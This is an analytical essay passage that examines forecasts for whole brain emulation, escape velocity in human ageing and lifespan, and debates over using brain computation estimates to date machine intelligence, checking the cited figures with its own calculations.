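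Even understanding the parts could be difficult. In 2008, electron microscopy seemed to be the only method that could show how synapses connect neurons, and it reveals little about their chemistry. An image shows the shape of a synapse, but building the model requires knowing what the synapse does. Sandberg and Bostrom list this among their main uncertainties, and suggest testing whether researchers can deduce function from images of a nervous system whose workings they already know. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, told MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that the document was not really a roadmap. He said it concentrated on collecting structural data and did not address how to work out what an unknown system does. The criticism has some force, because deducing function from a scan is one of the milestones the plan depends on.

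### Where the detail can stop

A brain consists of molecules, so copying its parts could mean copying every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom avoid this by assuming scale separation. They suppose that at some level of detail between single atoms and the whole brain, a simpler rule can summarise how everything smaller affects the larger parts. Computers have this property, so an emulator can ignore the electric currents in the original machine and track only the ones and zeros. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large-scale flow without modelling the small scale as well.

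It is not obvious which of these the brain resembles. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. The brain probably also contains chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. If so, no model could match a brain's exact activity for long. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that brains already work despite a lot of random noise. They require only that a model do something the original brain might have done, which it will if its errors are smaller than that noise. This is a good answer to the worry about chaos, but it does not establish scale separation, because leaving out an important chemical process could push the model consistently in one direction rather than add random noise.

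*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* accepts that emulation would be infeasible if no suitable level of detail existed. It proposes to look for one by trial and error, emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels and comparing the results with the real tissue.

### How the level of detail moves the date

The roadmap describes eleven levels, from abstract models of thought to quantum physics. For six of them, the table gives the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year when Sandberg and Bostrom expected that much computing power to be available for $1 million. They assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 years for the optimistic dates, following a trend in supercomputers, and every 6.4 years for the cautious dates, following a trend in ordinary computers.

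| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
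| 7. Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and movement of every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

For electrophysiology, the calculation divides the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments. Each takes 1,000 FLOPs to update and is updated 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. The same method gives 10^19 for the spiking network (10^15 connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 updates a second), ten times the printed figure. Correcting this apparent error would delay the date by only about four to six years. Both figures are well above Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17, largely because the roadmap's model updates every connection a thousand times a second, while Carlsmith counts only spike arrivals.

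In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Within that range, the choice of level changes the forecast date by 25 years on the optimistic trend and 45 on the cautious one. Two participants thought simpler models might be enough. Two others suggested the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and locations of groups of proteins.

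A model's level of detail also affects how much researchers have to understand. They can model whole brain regions with little computing, but they must first work out what each region does. A model of molecules relies on well-understood mechanics but needs enormous amounts of data and computing. The claim that nobody has to understand the brain is therefore most convincing for the models that are hardest to run.

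Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model at the level of electrophysiology is detailed enough. On the optimistic trend, $1 million would buy the necessary computing power by 2033. On the cautious trend, $1 million would not buy it until 2068, so a project would have to spend $1 billion to have it by 2049.

Actual prices have been between the two trends. The optimistic trend implies that $1 million would buy 10^16 FLOP/s by about 2012, and the cautious one by about 2029. In 2020, at the V100 price that Carlsmith used, $1 million bought a hundred chips with that much combined peak performance.

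### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

The roadmap's dates are only for hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to show how uncertainty about the inputs spreads the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios from these inputs:

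| Input | Values in the model |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of historical data |
| Start of large-scale research on scanning | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | Normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10 (negative values made positive) |
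| Time to learn how to turn a scan into a model | A broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same start |

Emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements is met. If the hardware is ready in 2050, the scanning in 2038 and the neuroscience in 2061, emulation arrives in 2061 in that scenario.

The median date was 2064. A quarter of the successful scenarios finished before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, while 2.4% finished before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If neuroscience comes last, cheap computers may already be available, and people could run a great many emulations almost immediately.

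The 2064 median comes from this model, though people sometimes attribute it to the 2008 roadmap. It applies only if emulation arrives at all. In 20% of the scenarios, computers never became good enough, and counting these would reduce the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate. The model also leaves out the possibility that emulation is impossible for another reason, such as a lack of scale separation.

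The results depend heavily on how Sandberg extended the trend in computing. The fitted curves diverged so much that the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 covered 37 powers of ten. With an older set of price data, the median date became earlier, 2059, but 51% of scenarios never succeeded. With a simple exponential trend, the median became later, 2115, even though an exponential never levels off, because the trend followed the slow long-run average and missed the faster progress after 2000.

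One of these alternatives delays the median by half a century, so Sandberg's claim that they do not change the conclusions drastically is hard to accept. He was more cautious about the inputs, describing the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. How long the neuroscience will take is especially hard to guess, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done.

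### What counts as an emulation

A forecast also needs a definition of success. The roadmap describes a brain by its internal state x, its inputs I and its outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f determines how the state changes from one moment to the next, and g determines what the brain does as a result. A simulation produces nearly the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also have the same f when each state of the model is matched to a state of the brain.

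Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make up a memory if asked about one from childhood that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory or report that there was none.

They also propose a minimum standard. According to the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a minimal brain emulation must:

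- include approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses
- represent the diversity of cell types
- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons without separate branches
- run on the timescale of spikes

The website's definition of a "whole brain" model requires it to cover at least 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume, while the technical report's definition requires 90% of the neurons.

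In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed. According to Schons, they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses. Without an accurate connectome, the model does not meet the minimum standard.

A model could meet the standard and still be inaccurate. The five requirements do not include learning, so a model whose connections never changed could qualify. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires more of a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must also grow and remove connections, model the branches of each neuron, include non-neural cells and interacting systems of chemical signals, and have a virtual body. The forecast date for a minimal emulation could therefore be much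 earlier than for a faithful one.

### Current dates for a human emulation

Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is among the earliest by a specialist. Schons expects the small-brain emulation that has to come first within three to eight years, and a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, gave the same three to eight years for fruit flies and zebrafish and said that human emulation was probably a few decades away. The institute was describing the report that Schons led and one of its own scientists co-wrote, so its statement is not independent support. The central estimates span nearly 80 years, from Schons's date through the Metaculus forecasters' 2073 to the surveyed neuroscientists' 2125.

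Much of the disagreement could come from different views about the data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and puts growth in researchers' ability to collect it at about fivefold per decade. The largest optical recordings cover about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would require collecting about 860,000 times as much data per second. At that rate of growth, reaching this capacity would take about 85 years.

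Researchers might not need to record everything in a brain to copy it. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a 2026 review of the problem. The review gives no date for such a copy and calls a map of every human synapse far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. It instead proposes combining detailed microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and an MRI scan of the whole brain. The goal is a model of one particular person, updated with new measurements, which is more ambitious than the generic brain in Schons's forecast.

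Schons doubts that anyone will record the activity of every neuron in a mouse brain before late this century, if ever. The late-2040s date for humans therefore depends on inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative, and the 2008 roadmap left a version of the same step for later researchers to demonstrate.

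## The case that ageing can be repaired faster than it builds up

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought. De Grey makes a similar argument about the body in *Escape Velocity* (2004). He thinks doctors could keep people from growing frail without understanding everything that makes them age, because they would only need to remove the damage now and then. The paper also explains how fast medicine would have to improve for people to stop dying of old age.

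### Seven kinds of damage

Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps a body alive, also has harmful side effects that build up over the years. De Grey sorts them into seven categories and proposes a repair for each.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells that the body does not replace | Stem cells that grow into new ones |
| Mutations in the cell nucleus, above all those that cause cancer | Removing cells' ability to rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
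| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power stations | Backup copies of the mitochondrial genes in the nucleus |
| Cells that have stopped dividing but do not die (senescent cells) | Killing or removing them |
| Chemical links that stiffen the tissue between cells | Drugs that break the links |
| Waste outside cells, such as the amyloid found in Alzheimer's disease | Vaccines that make the immune system clear it |
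| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |

In 2004 several prominent gerontologists hoped instead for drugs that would mimic a low-calorie diet, which lengthens life in nearly every species tested. They often predicted that such drugs would extend life by about 20%. De Grey expected much less, arguing that long-lived species gain proportionally less from the diet, probably not many more extra months than short-lived species gain. He also preferred repair because slowing the damage leaves existing damage in place and requires adjusting metabolism, which nobody fully understands. Repair requires only recognising the damage and knowing how to remove it.

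Many biologists use another list, the hallmarks of ageing. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* compares this list with de Grey's programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), and describes the hallmarks as the main processes that drive decline. De Grey told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that his own categories are more useful because each one comes with a general type of repair.

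De Grey's proposed repairs have changed since 2004. He once assumed that killing senescent cells would take gene therapy, but chemists have since found small molecules that do it. Sympathetic scientists found his cancer proposal the hardest to believe. He now favours a drug that kills cells as they try to rebuild their chromosome ends. The drug was in mid-stage clinical trials when he spoke to Jacobsen. These changes support his claim that engineers can find more than one way to fix a given kind of damage.

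They do not show that the list is complete, and the forecast depends heavily on that. Suppose each of the seven kinds of damage caused a seventh of the risk of death at every age, and doctors repaired six of them perfectly. The risk would fall by 86%, which on the Gompertz curve for US men is like becoming 23 years younger. But the risk from the unrepaired kind would keep doubling every eight years, and after 23 years the total would be back to its original level. If the missing kind caused only 1% of the risk, and everything else were perfectly repaired, that would take 54 years. De Grey expects researchers to use such delays to deal with whatever appears next. Nobody has yet lived to those ages, so nobody knows what will appear or how hard it will be to treat.

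### How fast death rates would have to fall

De Grey calls the required speed "actuarial escape velocity". It follows from the Gompertz law if death rates at every age also fall by a fraction r each calendar year:

death rate = a × exp(b × age − r × years from now)

Each year, ageing multiplies a person's risk of death by exp(b) and medical progress multiplies it by exp(−r), so the risk changes by a fraction of about b − r. If r is smaller than b, the risk still rises, but more slowly. If r equals b, the risk stays the same for as long as progress continues. If r is larger than b, the risk falls and remaining life expectancy grows.

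De Grey estimates that death rates must fall by about 10% a year, because they rise by about that much with each year of age in the range where most people die. *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (2018), a paper on pensions, puts that rise at about 9% for ages 35 to 95, and the curve for US men has a slope of 8.5%. The formula assumes that this slope, b, does not change. That fits the finding in *The Rhythm of Aging* (2025) that past gains probably came from lower and later mortality, with a stable slope.

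A group with a low threshold can still have a high risk of death. *Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* reports that death rates rise by only 5.6% per year of age among men in the lowest income percentile. By the formula, these men could escape with slower medical progress than richer men need. However, their death rates rise slowly because they are already high in middle age, so progress at that speed would only hold their risk at a high level.

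The table applies the formula to the curve for US men, treating b and r as continuous rates and assuming that progress never stops. It shows how long it would take for half of the men of a given age to die.

| Yearly fall in death rates (r) | Aged 40 now | Aged 60 now | Aged 80 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 years | 23 years | 9 years |
| 1.2% | 47 years | 25 years | 9 years |
| 8.5% (equal to b) | 400 years | 73 years | 13 years |
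| 10% | Never; 89% live indefinitely | Never; 53% live indefinitely | 15 years; 3% live indefinitely |

The results change little until r gets close to b, and then they change enormously. Age matters just as much, because progress at escape velocity keeps a person's risk steady but does not lower it. This is why de Grey wrote that, with a sustained 10% fall, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Applying the same reasoning to himself in an interview with Big Think, he said he expected to live to about 90 or 95 if the treatments came too late for him, and could put no number on it if they came in time.

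The 1.2% row is close to what rich countries have achieved. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that death rates at ages 65 and over in the longest-lived populations fell by 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, or about 1.2% a year (summary reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*). Escape velocity would require death rates to fall seven or eight times as fast.

Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for rejuvenation research, replies that those decades of medicine hardly tried to treat ageing itself. This is fair, and Olshansky's team also says it cannot quantify the effect of future treatments. But if past medicine doesn't show what repair can do, de Grey cannot use it to support a date either. His forecast has to depend on how well the treatments work and how soon they arrive.

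### Buying time for later treatments

The argument works even if medicine improves unevenly and no single generation of therapies cures ageing. De Grey expects the first generation to extend healthy life by perhaps 30%, which would give the people who receive it about 20 more years. A second generation could arrive in that time and give them another 30%, and so on.

On the mortality curve for US men, a treatment that made a 60-year-old's body equivalent to a 40-year-old's would cut his yearly risk of death from 0.95% to 0.17%. By 80, his risk would be back to 0.95%. To keep it from ever rising above that level, a new generation of therapy would have to arrive every 20 years, take another 20 years off his body's age, and so cut his death rate by 82%. At the recent pace in the longest-lived countries, death rates fall by about 22% in 20 years.

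De Grey argues that later generations of therapy need no new conceptual breakthroughs, only better versions of the same seven repairs. But Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024) points out that nobody is likely to know how a combination of therapies affects human lifespan until at least 10 to 20 years after people start taking it. Researchers might therefore have to design the second generation before they know how well the first one worked. Shorter-term signs of health could help if they turned out to predict who lives longer.

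### De Grey's dates

The 2004 essay gives two forecasts, one for mice and one for people. De Grey defines "robust mouse rejuvenation" as tripling the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain, with treatment starting when they have lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. He thought researchers had a high probability of achieving this within ten years if they received perhaps $100 million a year.

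He expected that result to change politics as well as science. Once people saw middle-aged mice rejuvenated, they would believe the same could happen to them, and he predicted "pandemonium" as they changed their careers and spending. Governments would then have a strong reason to pay for human therapies. The mouse result was therefore a step towards the human forecast as well as a test of the theory, but it did not come within the ten years.

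| When de Grey made the forecast | What he predicted | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Robust mouse rejuvenation, with adequate funding | By 2014 |
| 2004 | Effective human therapies in at least 25 years, and possibly 100 | 2029 to 2104 |
| About 2021 | A 50% chance of bringing ageing under medical control in as little as 15 years | 2036 |
| About 2024 | Escape velocity in 12 to 15 years, with at least a 10% chance that it takes 100 | Second half of the 2030s |
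| 2026 | At least a 50% chance of escape velocity | By 2040 |

The 2036 date comes from SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*, which cites the worldwide response to COVID-19 as one of the developments behind it. The forecast from about 2024 is in the interview with Jacobsen. According to Fight Aging!, de Grey gave the same 12 to 15 years at around that time for the first therapies that would add a few decades of healthy life. He seems to treat the arrival of these therapies and escape velocity as one event, because he assumes that anyone who gains a few decades will live to receive the next treatments. A demographer could not confirm escape velocity that early, because death rates would have to keep falling for years afterwards.

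The dates have moved only slightly later. The 2004 essay gave only an earliest date, 2029, so a 50% chance by 2040 does not contradict it. De Grey has also consistently allowed for a very long delay. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of success within 15 years and a 10% chance that it takes a century is hard to refute within the forecaster's lifetime, and much harder to check than the mouse forecast.

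### Kurzweil's recovered months

Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion from trends in computing. Fight Aging!'s *The Playboy Interview with Ray Kurzweil* (2017) describes him as fairly uninterested in the details of particular therapies, which he treats as consequences of growing computing power. In the Playboy interview, which GeekWire quoted in 2016, he expected people to reach escape velocity "around 2029".

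Kurzweil's date has since shifted. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that it would happen between 2029 and 2035. In an extract from his book published that month, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), he wrote "around 2030" and limited the claim to "the most diligent and informed people". By October 2025 he was saying "roughly 2032", in a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

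Kurzweil starts from the claim that people already get back part of each year they live. He told Science Friday that the figure was about four months, and by 2026 The News International reported it as five. Growth from four months to five in two years is about 12% a year, and at that rate the figure would reach twelve months in 2034. The closeness of this result to Kurzweil's own date means little, because the four and five months are round numbers that he has not derived from data.

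The formula for escape velocity gives a way to check them. If death rates rise by 8.5% with each year of age, a 1.2% fall makes everyone's risk equal to that of somebody about 1.7 months younger. Regaining four months a year would take a 2.8% annual fall, more than twice the rate in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Kurzweil's answer, in a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, is that the four-month figure applies to people who are diligent about health care and nutrition. But good habits mostly lower a person's risk once, so to regain four months every year, a diligent person would need a steady supply of new treatments that most other people were not getting.

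Kurzweil's second premise is that computers will take over most drug testing. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce in hours some of the key evidence on safety and effectiveness that clinical trials take years to produce. Simulated trials could also include far more patients, with many more combinations of illnesses. He accepts that a simulation might fail to detect that a drug is dangerous, and he expects regulators to resist, but he thinks the technology will prove reliable.

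His favourite example is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. He says the company used computers to sort through several billion possibilities in two days. The mRNA vaccines still took nine months to win approval, as the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* notes, because they needed testing, which was by then the slower step. Testing is also much harder for ageing. A vaccine trial can count infections within months, but a simulator of ageing would need checking against people who had taken a drug for many years.

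Kurzweil expects drugs to keep people alive until the 2030s, when tiny robots in the bloodstream would destroy pathogens and do some of the work of organs. In the Playboy interview, he expected people to start using such robots by the 2020s, so this forecast has slipped by about a decade. He expects people to start backing up their minds on computers in the 2040s, so his longest-range forecast of survival also depends on mind uploading. Like de Grey, he does not promise immortality, since a person with decades of life expectancy can still die in an accident tomorrow.

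### Amodei's doubled lifespan

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, including a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150. He says escape velocity might follow, though there is no guarantee that it is biologically possible.

Most of the essay's argument is about the speed of research. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Many could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that such discoveries depend mainly on talent, and that millions of AI researchers could make them at least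 ten times as fast. He doubts that they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because small effects are harder to detect.

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he calls another doubling "on trend". The result depends on how one extends the trend, since adding another 35 years gives 110 and multiplying by the same ratio again gives about 141.

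Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing children's deaths, and that slowing ageing would take different methods. He argues that science would probably find a way to continue the trend, because smooth trends usually combine very different contributions. That argument is weak here, because preventing children's deaths can add little more once nearly all children survive. To raise the median age at death for US men from 81 to 150, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age to about 1/340 of their present level. Halving the Gompertz slope would raise the median to about 147, but the twentieth-century trend is not evidence that medicine can do either.

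His two biological reasons are that some drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a human body could be made to. Even if the drugs lengthened human life by the same percentage as in rats, they would raise a life expectancy of 75 only to between 94 and 112. De Grey's argument about low-calorie diets suggests that the gain might be smaller. If the drugs work in a similar way to those diets, people might gain only about as many months as rats do, which is 9 to 18 for a rat that would otherwise live three years.

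In January 2025 Amodei defended the prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him calling it "not at all crazy" if one believes that people would have doubled the lifespan in a century anyway and that AI can compress that century of progress into five to ten years. The first condition is the biological premise, and faster research cannot make it true. The second makes the date depend on AI forecasts, because the five to ten years start only when powerful AI arrives. On what Amodei called an aggressive timeline, the essay's predictions would come true between 2031 and 2036. He left mind uploading out of that period because he thought it would probably be too difficult even with powerful AI.

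Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biological measure of ageing that stays accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve people's scores on it. Without such a measure, every trial of a drug against ageing could take decades. He adds that scientists might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts and not know it yet, because nobody would have had time to live to 150.

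## Two opposite objections to dating machines from brains

Kurzweil and Amodei both expect AI to speed up medicine, so their dates for longer lives depend on their dates for AI. Critics have raised opposite objections to using brains to predict when AI will arrive. Some argue that the brain is much more complicated than the forecasters assume, which would make the dates too early. Yudkowsky argues that knowing the brain's computing capacity barely helps predict when people will build AI, and that Cotra's dates are too late.

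### The size of the genome

In 2010 Kurzweil used the human genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. The genome has about three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each holds two bits, so the genome holds six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with about a million lines of code.

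The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, but no plan of the brain. A brain forms as billions of cells interact, and what each cell does depends on its surroundings and its history. By Kurzweil's method, a protein called RHEB would take up about 12 bytes of code, but nobody could work out from those bytes that RHEB helps control how fast cells multiply. Biologists learned that only by altering proteins and measuring the effects on others. Myers thought that anyone simulating a brain from its genome would need such knowledge of every protein involved.

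Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain that way. He was answering people who thought the job would take trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain repeats the same parts many times, including a module of four neuron types that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) accepted that the parts repeat but pointed out that even neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections, and that the genome does not specify those differences. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a chip and concludes that all the software it runs must be simple.

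The neurologist Steven Novella added, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that experience supplies some of the brain's information. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Kurzweil is right that most of the brain's detail cannot be in the genome. A list of where each of 10^14 synapses leads would need about 37 bits per synapse, enough to pick out one neuron among 10^11. That is about 460 trillion bytes, or 18 million times the 25 million bytes Kurzweil allowed for the brain. Growth rules, chance and experience must produce the rest of the detail. Every healthy child ends up with different connections, so no particular set is necessary for intelligence. But copying a particular person requires measuring that person's connections, so the genome argument gives no reason to expect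 mind uploading sooner.

Myers's chip comparison also goes too far. Somebody has to write a chip's software and install it, but an embryo grows a brain without any such step. Novella's point is harder to answer, because a machine would need some equivalent of a child's experience. If developers provide it through training, the million lines describe only a program that can learn, and somebody still has to pay for the training. A short program can also be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, so knowing the length of the right one barely helps anyone write it.

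Cotra's genome anchor uses the same count without the compression, so Myers's objection applies to it too. But the anchor had only 10% of the weight, and its median was near the middle of her range, so dropping it would hardly change her forecast.

Myers's best criticism is about the date. Kurzweil expected exponential growth in knowledge to let people understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. But he gave no measure of how much neuroscientists already knew, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning. Myers remarked that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but will not become a million dollars in 20 years. Growing that much would take nearly 27 doublings, or about 380 years at 5% interest. To do it in 20 years, the money would have to double every nine months.

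### Whether understanding gets harder

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a related argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They expected human-level software to require a deep scientific understanding of the mind. They argued that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make further progress. They called this growing difficulty the "complexity brake".

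Kurzweil answered that engineers can ignore most of the complexity. To build an artificial pancreas, they can work out what one insulin-producing cell does and apply the same model to the others, without simulating every part of every cell. He also repeated the genome argument that the brain cannot contain trillions of separately designed circuits because the genome is too small to specify them.

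The pancreas example shows that a simple model can replace a complicated cell once somebody knows the cell's job. Insulin-producing cells all do roughly the same job, and physiologists already knew what it was. Neurons do many different jobs, most of which nobody has identified, and the example doesn't show how long identifying them would take. Allen and Greaves show that falling computer prices don't measure progress in neuroscience. But they offered no alternative measure, so the complexity brake can't be used to calculate a later date either. The brake also matters much less if developers can train a machine without understanding how it thinks, as Cotra assumed.

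### Dettmers's higher estimate

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers quantified the complaint about complexity. He objected that Kurzweil counted only neurons, synapses and firing rates, and relied on the neuroscience of 2005. Researchers had known for some years that dendrites can produce their own spikes, which affect how a neuron responds to its other inputs, but they didn't have the data to show that these spikes are important for processing information until 2013.

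Dettmers therefore treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies grids of numbers, called filters, to its inputs. He gave the cerebellum's tiny granule neurons filters of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers, representing three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps, and its huge Purkinje neurons filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5. His total for the whole brain was about 10^21 FLOP/s, which he considered a lower bound because it left out learning, glia and most of the chemistry inside neurons.

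The leading supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, reached 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that Dettmers thought reflected practical work better than the usual one. Performance would have to double 21 times to close the gap. That would happen by 2037 if it doubled about every year, by 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, the average of the previous six decades, and by 2078 if it doubled every three years. Dettmers leaned towards 2078 because the links between chips were improving slowly, and he thought the true date might be after 2100.

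If Dettmers had used Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the gap would have been less than one doubling, so the long delay comes almost entirely from how he models a neuron. His total is also close to the physical ceiling that Carlsmith estimated from the brain's energy supply, about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If that ceiling is right, the true figure is at most seven times Dettmers's lower bound, and for his bound to hold, the brain would have to compute almost as efficiently as physics allows.

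Dettmers says that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computing, while the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the cortex, performs almost all of the important functions. A more efficient way to do the cerebellum's work could therefore avoid most of the computing. Dettmers thinks it arrogant to expect such shortcuts, because evolution has spent hundreds of millions of years adapting brains to make the best use of limited food. But a design that saves energy in living cells does not necessarily minimise the number of operations a chip needs to do the same job. He accepts that engineers need not copy every detail of the brain, and that the question is how much detail to copy. His calculation shows how much computing it would take to include dendritic spikes, but not that a machine needs them.

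### Yudkowsky's comparison with watts

If Yudkowsky is right, a better estimate of the brain's computing power would not help forecasters date machine intelligence. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know almost nothing about the other two.

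He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the smartest people have an IQ of 190, a minimum that is now 200 will fall to their level in 15 years, but one that is now 250 will take 90 years. Even with a perfectly reliable trend, nobody can predict the date without knowing the starting point.

Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing power machine intelligence would need. Yudkowsky replies that machines use computing power so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 used 24 million watts and still didn't match human intelligence. He thinks comparing watts looks sillier than comparing computation only because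 people know more about how brains and chips use energy than about how they use computation.

One difference is speed. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises something. It compensates by having billions of neurons work at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in a row. It can simulate a slow parallel machine by doing each part in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps need the result of the one before. Yudkowsky concludes that a skilled enough programmer could build a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses.

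He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Jacob Cannell disagrees in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, saying that practical computers are approaching their physical limits and that the brain is already roughly at them. Neither claim settles how much computing a mind needs, because efficient neurons could be running a wasteful algorithm, or the reverse.

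Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast in watts seriously if the evidence for it were as good. AI would need to have improved steadily as its power use increased, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use, and begun recognising images and speech when its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure than power. He thinks computing is a better measure, and that more power would help mainly by providing more computing.

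This is a good reason to treat FLOPs differently from watts, but it supports using computing to measure progress more than it supports using the brain's figure as the threshold for machine intelligence. Cotra's comparison of a game-playing program with a honeybee provides only rough evidence about that threshold.

### Why Yudkowsky expected earlier dates

An irrelevant number could be too high or too low, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that Cotra's dates were too late. He argues that researchers rarely lose knowledge and are always looking for more efficient methods, so the amount of computing they need tends to fall.

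Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on using biology watch how the computing requirement moves between two "bad anchors", the computing needed to rerun evolution and the computing one brain does. In 1960, somebody with unlimited computing and no good theory might have had to rerun evolution, which would take about 10^43 operations. By 2020, researchers could train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky says this lowered the requirement by a factor of about 10^10, towards the brain anchor, and he expected it to keep moving in that direction.

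Another fall of that size would move the date implied by Cotra's medium-horizon anchor from about 2045 to 2020. The anchor required 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020. Dividing that by 10^10 leaves 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $30 million at her 2020 prices, an amount developers could already afford.

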